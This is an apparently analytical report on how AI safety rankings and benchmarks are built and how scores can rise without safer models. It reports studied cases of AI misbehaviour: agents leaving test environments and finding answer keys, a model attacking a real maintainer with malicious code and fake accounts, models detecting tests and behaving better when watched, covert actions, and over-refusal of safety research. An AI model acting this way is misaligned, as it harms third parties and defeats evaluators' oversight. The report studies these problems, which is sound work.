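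Of the other rankings, SaferAI's and Stanford's are based entirely on documents, and FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's entirely on test results. Gray Swan's cheating rate comes closest to an outcome measure, since it records what agents did rather than what a company promised, but the tasks are staged and nobody is hurt when an agent fails.

There is a good argument for this choice of evidence. New York could grade bypass surgery by deaths because a few patients in every hundred died. Many of the harms that AI rankings cover, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a company losing control of its own system, are very rare or have never happened. Every company's count might be zero until a disaster happened, so a ranking based on those counts would be useless. The argument is weaker for more common harms, such as fraud or self-harm linked to chatbots, because there are already cases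 to count.

### What would AI's denominator be?

Like death rates, the test-based rankings have a denominator, the group of cases over which the rate is calculated. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. In the main benchmarks, every model also faces the same tasks, so nobody has to correct for one model getting harder cases, as they would when comparing hospitals that treat different patients.

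The obvious denominator for harm outside the laboratory is the number of users. Suppose company A has 100 million users and 40 serious incidents in a year, while company B has 5 million users and 10 incidents. B's rate is five times A's (2 incidents per million users against 0.4), but a list of incidents makes A look four times as dangerous. The incident indicator in the AI Safety Index records publicly reported cases. Its definition doesn't mention the number of users, though an expert may allow for it informally.

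The number of users is the wrong denominator for some incidents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. No customer was involved. A better denominator for such accidents would be the number of tasks agents carried out, including tasks inside the company, but only the developers have that figure.

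Counting the incidents is harder still. A hospital knows which patients died, but an AI developer may never learn what people did with its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he admitted not knowing how its system had been used. Developers that look for misuse find more of it. The institute gives OpenAI credit for regularly publishing reports on malicious uses of its models that it has stopped. In a simple count of known misuse, those reports would make OpenAI look worse than a company that never checked, just as hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots reported more of them.

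### What would risk adjustment mean?

Even a correct rate per user would be unfair to a company whose customers use its product in riskier ways. The method used for hospitals would work here if someone had the data. Suppose that across the industry there is 1 serious incident a year for every million people who use AI for office work, and 10 for every million who use it as a companion. Two companies have 10 million users each:

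| | Office users | Companion users | Expected incidents | Actual incidents | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company C | 9 million | 1 million | 9 + 10 = 19 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Company D | 1 million | 9 million | 1 + 90 = 91 | 60 | 0.7 |

Company D had twice as many incidents as company C, but D had fewer than the industry would have had with the same customers, and C had more. To make this comparison, a publisher would need each company's number of users by type of use and a common definition of a serious incident. None of the rankings described above has both, and none calculates the expected harm for each company.

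Whether to adjust grades for a model's capability is a harder question. A more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail, so its developer may feel entitled to the same allowance as a hospital that takes very sick patients. But the developer decides how capable to make its model, whereas a hospital doesn't make its patients sick before they arrive. Capability may be more like a complication that begins in hospital, which a fair risk adjustment shouldn't count in the hospital's favour. Adjusting for capability is probably right for comparing the skill of companies' safety staff, but readers who want to know which company exposes the public to the most danger need grades without that adjustment.

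One publisher, F5, which sells security products, lists each model's average performance beside its security score in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.32 for security and 31.10% for performance. Listing both scores shows readers that a very secure model may also be less capable, for attackers as well as for everyone else. But the leaderboard has no benchmark for how secure a model of that ability should be, equivalent to a hospital's expected death rate.

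## Have AI developers changed since they were first graded?

The leading AI developers publish more about safety than they did in December 2024, when the first AI Safety Index came out. Since then, four of them have weakened their promises to stop development if their models became too dangerous. The rankings clearly caused companies to tell the graders more. Every other change has at least one rival explanation, such as new laws, lawsuits or competition.

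### Grades over four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies, and the institute has graded all six again in each later edition.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
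| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average of the first six** | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average for the original six companies rose by 0.38 points, roughly the difference between a D+ and a C−. The average for all companies rose only from 1.25 to 1.27, because the three newcomers scored badly.

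Most of the original companies' gain came between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute also changed its test the most. In the first edition, the transparency domain included lobbying, and reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing safety laws. For the second edition, the institute moved lobbying to another domain and added indicators such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

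Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gained about two full grades in the revised domain, which alone raised their overall scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Anthropic's total gain between the two editions was 0.51. Google DeepMind's was 0.21, so its average across the other five domains fell. Some of the improvement in transparency was probably real, but a company that disclosed nothing new could also have gained.

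The graders changed as well, and only four people (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur) sat on all four panels. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether those four saw the same improvement as the full panel.

DeepSeek's scores give a rough idea of how much the grading itself can vary. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the company had no published safety framework throughout. Z.ai's score also rose by half a point in December 2025 and then fell. By that December, the Future of Life Institute had given reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and added Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, to the panel. Both changes may have raised the Chinese companies' scores, though they don't explain the later fall. If scores can rise and fall by half a point like this, only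 OpenAI's gain of 0.96 and Meta's of 0.67 stand out clearly among the original six companies.

### Frameworks and Meta's rise

Companies' documents are easier to compare over time than their grades. In December 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework. Meta and xAI have since published theirs, so five of the nine companies now have one. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral still have none.

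Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed framework and more internal and external testing. But its score rose by only 0.22, from 1.10, and it would have come fourth even without that increase, because xAI and Z.ai, which had ranked just above it, both fell below 1.10. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

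### Weaker pledges to pause

All six companies in the first edition had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul. They promised to define unacceptable levels of risk and to set conditions for pausing development if they could not manage that risk.

By July 2026, reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from such promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing unilaterally, but under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it will only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

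A careful company can reasonably argue that if it stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the public may be no safer. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for one. But these proposals depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. They don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and no company has offered to go first.

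The grades barely reflect the retreat. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a D+ in the first edition to a B− in July 2026, its best so far. Reviewers for the July edition complained that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though they still considered its framework the most detailed and credited its plans for outside review. The first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses, but the institute dropped it when it adopted SaferAI's four broader indicators.

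### Fewer trials with human participants

A human uplift trial tests whether people do better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with a model's help. These trials are among the most direct measures of whether a model makes an attack easier. The first edition listed uplift trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By July 2025 Anthropic was the only company to have run a trial on biological risks. A year later, no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute graded.

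The institute has scored uplift trials in every edition, so the prospect of a better grade wasn't enough to keep companies running them. They may have stopped because the trials need volunteers, expert judges and weeks of work, and companies now replace their flagship models every few months. A company may also have run trials on a model that the institute did not select.

Plans for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities have not improved much either. In July 2025 the institute asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect". A year later, reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy. The best grade in that domain is a D+, the same as in the first edition.

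### xAI's fall

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, and its score almost halved, from 1.17 to 0.65. Reviewers found large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities and no clear link between the results and its decisions about releasing models. They also cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

xAI had answered the institute's survey for all three earlier editions but did not answer this one. With equal weights, the missing reply explains at most about 0.07 points of its 0.52-point fall. It may also have cost xAI points indirectly, because the reviewers had less evidence to work with.

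### Transparency scores rose, then fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score on Stanford's index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

Much of the early rise came from the 2024 switch to asking developers for reports. The researchers found that the average developer disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If each disclosure earned a point, together they would account for about four fifths of the 21-point rise. The public learned something new, so the improvement was real, but the fact that companies answered the researchers' questions doesn't show that they had become more open in general.

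The 2025 fall in the average score has at least three possible causes. The researchers added new indicators, for example on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points on these. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which changed which companies were averaged. Finally, companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the average would fall if fewer companies did so.

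Companies may also have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives this explanation and cites large gaps in what companies disclose about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The averages alone can't show how much each cause contributed. A fair test would compare only the companies in both editions, using only the indicators that stayed the same.

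Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in a very good one. The pattern was somewhat similar in New York, where a public mark for high mortality affected hospitals more than one for low mortality. Smaller companies may see more to gain from a high score. AI21 Labs, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

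### Did the rankings cause any of this?

The clearest effect of the AI Safety Index is that more companies now answer the survey that the institute sends out for it. Two of six companies gave substantive answers for the first edition, three of seven in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026. OpenAI refused to take part in the first edition but has answered every time since. The survey would not exist without the index, so the index must have caused this change.

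The companies' interest in their grades only partly explains the higher response rate. The survey also became much less work to answer, with 85 questions in the first version and 34 in the second. Participation has also stalled. Meta replied for the first time in 2026, but xAI, which had replied before, did not. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never replied.

Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, believes the effect goes further. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the replies showed companies cared. As an example of a practical improvement, he said Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Tegmark may well know what companies say in private, but he also has an interest in the index's success.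 No company, employee or investor appears to have publicly described a case in which a grade led a company to change a safety practice.

Whistleblower policies are still the best candidate for a change that the ranking helped to cause. In July 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies, as OpenAI had done. By December, Anthropic had shared more details and promised to publish its policy, which it did by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed some details, but neither they nor xAI have published a full policy.

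The timing suggests that the advice may have been the cause, but doesn't prove it. In September 2025, California passed a law that, among other things, protects AI company employees who report serious dangers, which gave companies another reason to improve their policies.

OpenAI's own policy shows the risk of reading too much into such sequences. In the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) gives the policy's publication as one reason OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. But according to the institute's full report, OpenAI published the policy only after journalists had revealed that the company restricted employees from criticising it, so the ranking rewarded a change that bad publicity had already produced.

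xAI's answers to the first survey allow a similar check. The company replied that it would specify how much risk it was willing to accept in an "upcoming" framework and that it would "write up whistleblower protections soon". It gave both answers before it received its first grade. xAI did later publish the framework, but a low grade can't have given it the idea. More than a year and a half later, it still had not published a whistleblower policy, despite three more rounds of grades.

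### How companies have answered their critics

Few companies have responded publicly to their grades. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe is itself dangerous.

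Mistral is right about some of the indicators. A developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, and can't easily stop customers from removing the safeguards. But a developer that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, and Mistral has published neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

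Axios also objects that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel that worried less about losing control of AI might give better grades for existential safety, where even Anthropic has never scored above a D+, but it would have less reason to disagree about whether a company has published a framework. The institute publishes this kind of evidence in full, so a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point to the error.

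The institute accepts some of the criticism. In July 2025 it described its method as "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which operate under different rules and publish less. It later produced a guide to Chinese regulation in response, so the institute, like the companies, has changed its behaviour since 2024.

### Laws, lawsuits and competition

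The Seoul commitments explain the first versions of Meta's and xAI's frameworks better than the rankings do, because both companies had already promised to write one when the institute issued its first grades. Z.ai made the same promise but has still not published a framework after four poor grades, so neither a pledge nor a ranking is enough by itself.

Later improvements to the frameworks coincide with new laws. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, was the first American law to require leading AI developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add further requirements. Companies can also sign a code of practice that helps them comply with the European Union's AI Act. The institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

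All five American companies in the index have a framework, but none of the four from China and Europe does. The institute has given low grades to companies in both groups, so low grades can't explain the difference. American state laws or the expectations of American customers and investors might. European rules seem to have had less effect, at least on Mistral, which is based in the European Union. Signing the European code can't explain Meta's framework, because the institute was still urging Meta to sign in December 2025, after the framework had come out.

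The European code may have had more influence on disclosure. Its signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 transparency index, mainly because they disclosed more about what happens after they release a model. However, companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Lawsuits pressure companies to prevent harm to users, which the rankings measure poorly. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that grades for current harms fell in December 2025, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT, and that reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide. If OpenAI improves its safeguards, the prospect of paying damages will probably have mattered more than the reviewers' advice.

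Governments can also act far more forcefully than a grader. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Medical providers responded most clearly to published scores when someone also had power over them, but the institute has no such power over AI companies.

Competition mostly pushes developers the other way. Tegmark told Kulp that even companies with the best intentions have a reason to release products before their rivals do, instead of spending more time making them safe. The weakened pause pledges fit this account, because several now depend explicitly on what competitors do. The pledges might have become weaker still without the rankings, but there is no ungraded version of Anthropic or OpenAI to compare them with.

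### Why a comparison of nine companies settles so little

A difference-in-differences study would need ungraded companies similar to the graded ones, but the index already covers most leading developers, and those it leaves out differ in important ways. Safe Superintelligence, for example, wants to build very powerful AI but had not released a model when the institute chose companies for its second edition. Ungraded companies can also read the reports and respond to them, much as Ontario's hospitals did when newspapers covered other hospitals' scores.

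The small number of companies is another problem. DeepSeek joined in July 2025, when the other six already had a grade. If a first grade had no effect, and all seven companies were equally likely to improve the most over the following months, DeepSeek would still have a one in seven (14%) chance of improving the most. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%, so even the most favourable result possible would not be convincing.

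After its first grade, DeepSeek improved the most of the seven companies, gaining 0.65 points between July and December 2025, but it had lost most of that gain by the next edition. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11 after its first grade. Two companies are too few to show whether a first grade spurs a company to act. Even Ontario's trial, which randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations, was too small to rule out a modest effect.

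Researchers could instead compare scored and unscored practices within the same company. If rankings work, the scored practices should improve more. The index offers a few examples because its indicators have changed. The first edition had an indicator for military uses of AI, the next two did not, and the fourth has one again. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their earlier bans on military use. Pledges to pause also weakened after the index stopped scoring them separately. But uplift trials disappeared even though the institute scored them throughout.

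These examples are too few to support a conclusion, and the institute did not choose its indicators at random. It brought back the military indicator because companies were doing more military work, so a researcher could easily mistake the reason for scoring a practice for an effect of scoring it. Even a clear difference between scored and unscored practices might mean that companies had shifted effort to the scored ones without becoming safer overall. Random selection would keep researchers from confusing the reason for scoring with its effect, but it would not rule out a shift in effort. The institute could collect evidence on twice as many practices as it meant to publish, choose half at random to score, and compare the two halves a year later.

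Researchers could also study the dates of companies' documents without anyone's cooperation, because web archives show roughly when each company published or revised a policy. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its last three editions on 24 June 2025, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. If new policies cluster in the weeks before those dates, companies are probably writing them with the graders in mind. If they cluster before laws take effect, the laws are the likelier cause.

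## How can an AI safety score rise without safer AI?

An AI developer's score can rise without its models becoming safer, for example because the test, the version tested or the effort spent looking for faults has changed. When hospitals improved their figures without improving care, somebody usually had to do something, such as refuse a patient or add a diagnosis to a form. But an AI score can rise even when nobody at the company is trying to raise it, because models can learn to behave differently when they are being tested.

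### Testing many versions and listing the best

An AI developer can put ten versions of a model through the same test and publish the best result, whereas a hospital can't operate on the same patients ten times. Suppose every version wrongly helps with 10% of harmful requests, and the test contains 200 of them. Each version will fail 20 times on average, but the count typically varies by about 4 in either direction through chance. The table shows what happens if the developer reports only its best result.

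| Versions tested | Failures in the best result, on average | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 18 | 9% |
| 10 | 14 | 7% |
| 27 | 12 | 6% |

All the versions are equally safe, so the apparent improvement is luck. If the developer tested the best-scoring version on 200 new requests, it would probably fail about 20 times again. This is the same regression to the mean that made New York's worst hospitals look better.

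The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models' general ability. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test many versions in private and make only one public. The researchers counted 27 private models tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 by Google and none by academic laboratories.

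The researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulation of submitting more versions is less convincing, because they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

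LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, and that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since a rough calculation for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of its contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

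LMArena adds that the advantage fades as new visitors vote. If the score is roughly an average of old and new votes, another 3,000 votes would halve the advantage. LMArena is also right that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, but a developer who keeps the higher of two such scores still benefits from the error. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and LMArena is defending its own product.

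None of this proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone. LMArena allowed private testing, and every developer has to choose between candidate versions before a release. Choosing by score can also pick a version that people really prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit.

Meta's conduct after the private tests is harder to defend. The Llama 4 model it listed was tuned to appeal to human voters and differed from the one it offered for download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta clearly customised the model on purpose, but LMArena described the problem as a different reading of its rules, not as deception.

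A developer could do the same with any public safety benchmark, because it can run the test as often as it likes before choosing which version to release. This is harder with Gray Swan's private tests, because developers don't run them.

### Training for the test

Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. If a model can solve 70% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76%. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

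Training on material similar to a test can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that such training can raise a test score substantially without making a model much better at other tasks.

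A capable model can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model inferred from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic reported the incident itself, and nothing suggests that the company wanted the model to cheat.

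Scores on some safety tests rise with general ability, even if no one cheats. A model that knows more facts will give fewer false answers on a truthfulness test, so its developer can get a better "safety" score just by making the model more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and with the computing power used to train them. On about half of the benchmarks, scores closely tracked one or both. These benchmarks included tests of truthfulness and of resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Scores on tests of bias, and of resistance to attackers who adapt to the model, were much less closely related to ability.

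Suppose a company's new model scores 80% on a truthfulness test, up from 70% for the old one, but other models of the same general ability also average 80%. Users benefit from more accurate answers, but the score is no evidence that the company has put more work into safety. It is also a poor measure of dangers that grow with ability. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models got worse safety scores on tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company could therefore do well on those tests because its model is too weak to be much use. These results are from 2024, and the relationship may differ for newer models and tests.

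Many benchmarks consist of direct questions, and good answers to them don't guarantee good behaviour in a long task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

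*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The researchers edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions to its notes, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

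These models would have scored well on a safety benchmark made up of such questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to check. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training a model on examples of the desired behaviour is often not enough. The company got better results by teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others, and even training on fictional stories that looked nothing like its tests helped. A developer who trains only on examples that resemble a test may therefore improve the score more than the model's behaviour elsewhere.

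### Refusing harmless requests

The simplest way for a model to pass a test of harmful requests is to refuse nearly everything. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 2 |
| Model B | 99 | 30 |

B scores higher on a test that contains only harmful requests because it stops four more of them. But it also turns away nearly a third of the people who had a legitimate reason to ask, perhaps including someone who wanted to know which medicines are dangerous to take together. Surgeons who refuse high-risk patients improve their scores in much the same way. FAR.AI's ranking estimates the cost of getting past a model's safeguards, and a model that refused every request would come first on that measure.

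AISI found a form of this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to do, so the lack of confirmed sabotage is less reassuring for these two models than for the others.

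The test covers one unusual kind of work, and newer models have replaced both models tested, so it is a poor guide to how often today's models refuse ordinary users. It is also not evidence that Anthropic encouraged the refusals to improve a score. Safety research often involves asking a model about deception or sabotage, and a cautious model may misclassify such requests as harmful. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep refusals down, because customers will leave a model that keeps refusing their requests.

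### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes the model mentions its suspicion in its written reasoning, which researchers can read. At other times the only sign is in its internal activity.

Vishwarupe and colleagues collected figures on how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic used a tool for reading a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and below 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour, about 9% of transcripts included a statement by the model that it might be in a test. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between 9% and 26% doesn't show how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

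Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks in ordinary use but in 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 26% of the test tasks, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.26 × 1% + 0.74 × 10%, or 7.7%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The new version seems to misbehave about a third as often as the old one, but it still misbehaves in 10% of tasks in ordinary use.

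An AI safety score can rise without safer AI even if no one at the company plans it. Developers train their models in artificial situations and reward good behaviour there. A model that has learned to behave well only in such situations earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. A developer that then releases the version with the best test results may favour one that is good at spotting tests.

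Running more of the same tests doesn't solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use, and they prove that an average score isn't enough to determine it. For example, a model that behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every ordinary one would average 50% over an equal mix of the two. So would a model that behaves well half the time in both, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

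The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, altered models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such thoughts. Training against covert actions reduced them but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test.

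Other researchers have found weaker effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment with open-weight models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the answers little, if at all. In another experiment, the effect on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction. The safest reading is that recognising a test matters a lot for some models and kinds of behaviour, and that rankers can't assume it affects every company's score equally.

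AISI's simulation shows how this could distort a ranking. Of the seven models Järviniemi and colleagues compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. It would have ranked best on attack rate, but the researchers think part of its improvement over earlier Claude models may be because it was more aware that it might be being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

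Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company declined to give full results for one set of tests because the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, and it probably detected tests even when its outputs didn't mention them. A publisher that leaves such models out will have gaps in its ranking, perhaps especially among the newest models, but including them may reward models for detecting tests.

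Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor evidence, that the software project's maintainer was simulated, and used this to justify the attack. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model labels the situation a simulation, because some models do this in real use too. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test, since it may have behaved well because it was being tested.

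A test can also misrepresent ordinary use even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by AISI on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. If the publisher reworded such a test, a developer's score could improve without any change to the model.

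### Policies that exist on paper

When a ranking grades safety frameworks, a company earns marks for what it has written, and it can change the text or ignore it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add stronger safeguards once a model correctly answers half the questions on a test of dangerous biology. A new model scores 55%, and the company raises the threshold to 70% before releasing it. The framework can keep its marks for having a measurable threshold, even though the company released the model without the stronger safeguards. The change might be justified, for example if the test had turned out to be much easier than real laboratory work. A grader would need to see the company's reasons to judge.

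Anthropic's framework grade rose even though the company had weakened its pause pledge. But Anthropic published the new wording, so this does not prove that it was trying to win a better grade.

A company that quietly ignores its own policy is much harder to catch. Outsiders need data on what it actually does, as the case of Chatbot Arena shows. The site's operators had committed in December 2024 to show models to visitors at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues collected thousands of contests from the site in early 2025 and found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while those of a small company called Reka never exceeded 3.3%. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

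LMArena replied that its policy lets it show the best models more often, and it promised to mark retired models clearly. The researchers could check LMArena's practice because the contests took place on a public website. But when an AI company decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, outsiders usually see only the company's published conclusion.

### Finding fewer faults by looking less

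A developer that searches harder for faults will find more to report, as hospitals did with blood clots. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how much an incident count can depend on the search.

In July Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

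Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent testing organisation, the company found a set that its scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other incident as serious. A better search had raised the known total by a third without any change in the models' past behaviour, and a company that had never searched might have reported no incidents at all.

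More disclosures followed on 9 October in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had little real-world effect. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

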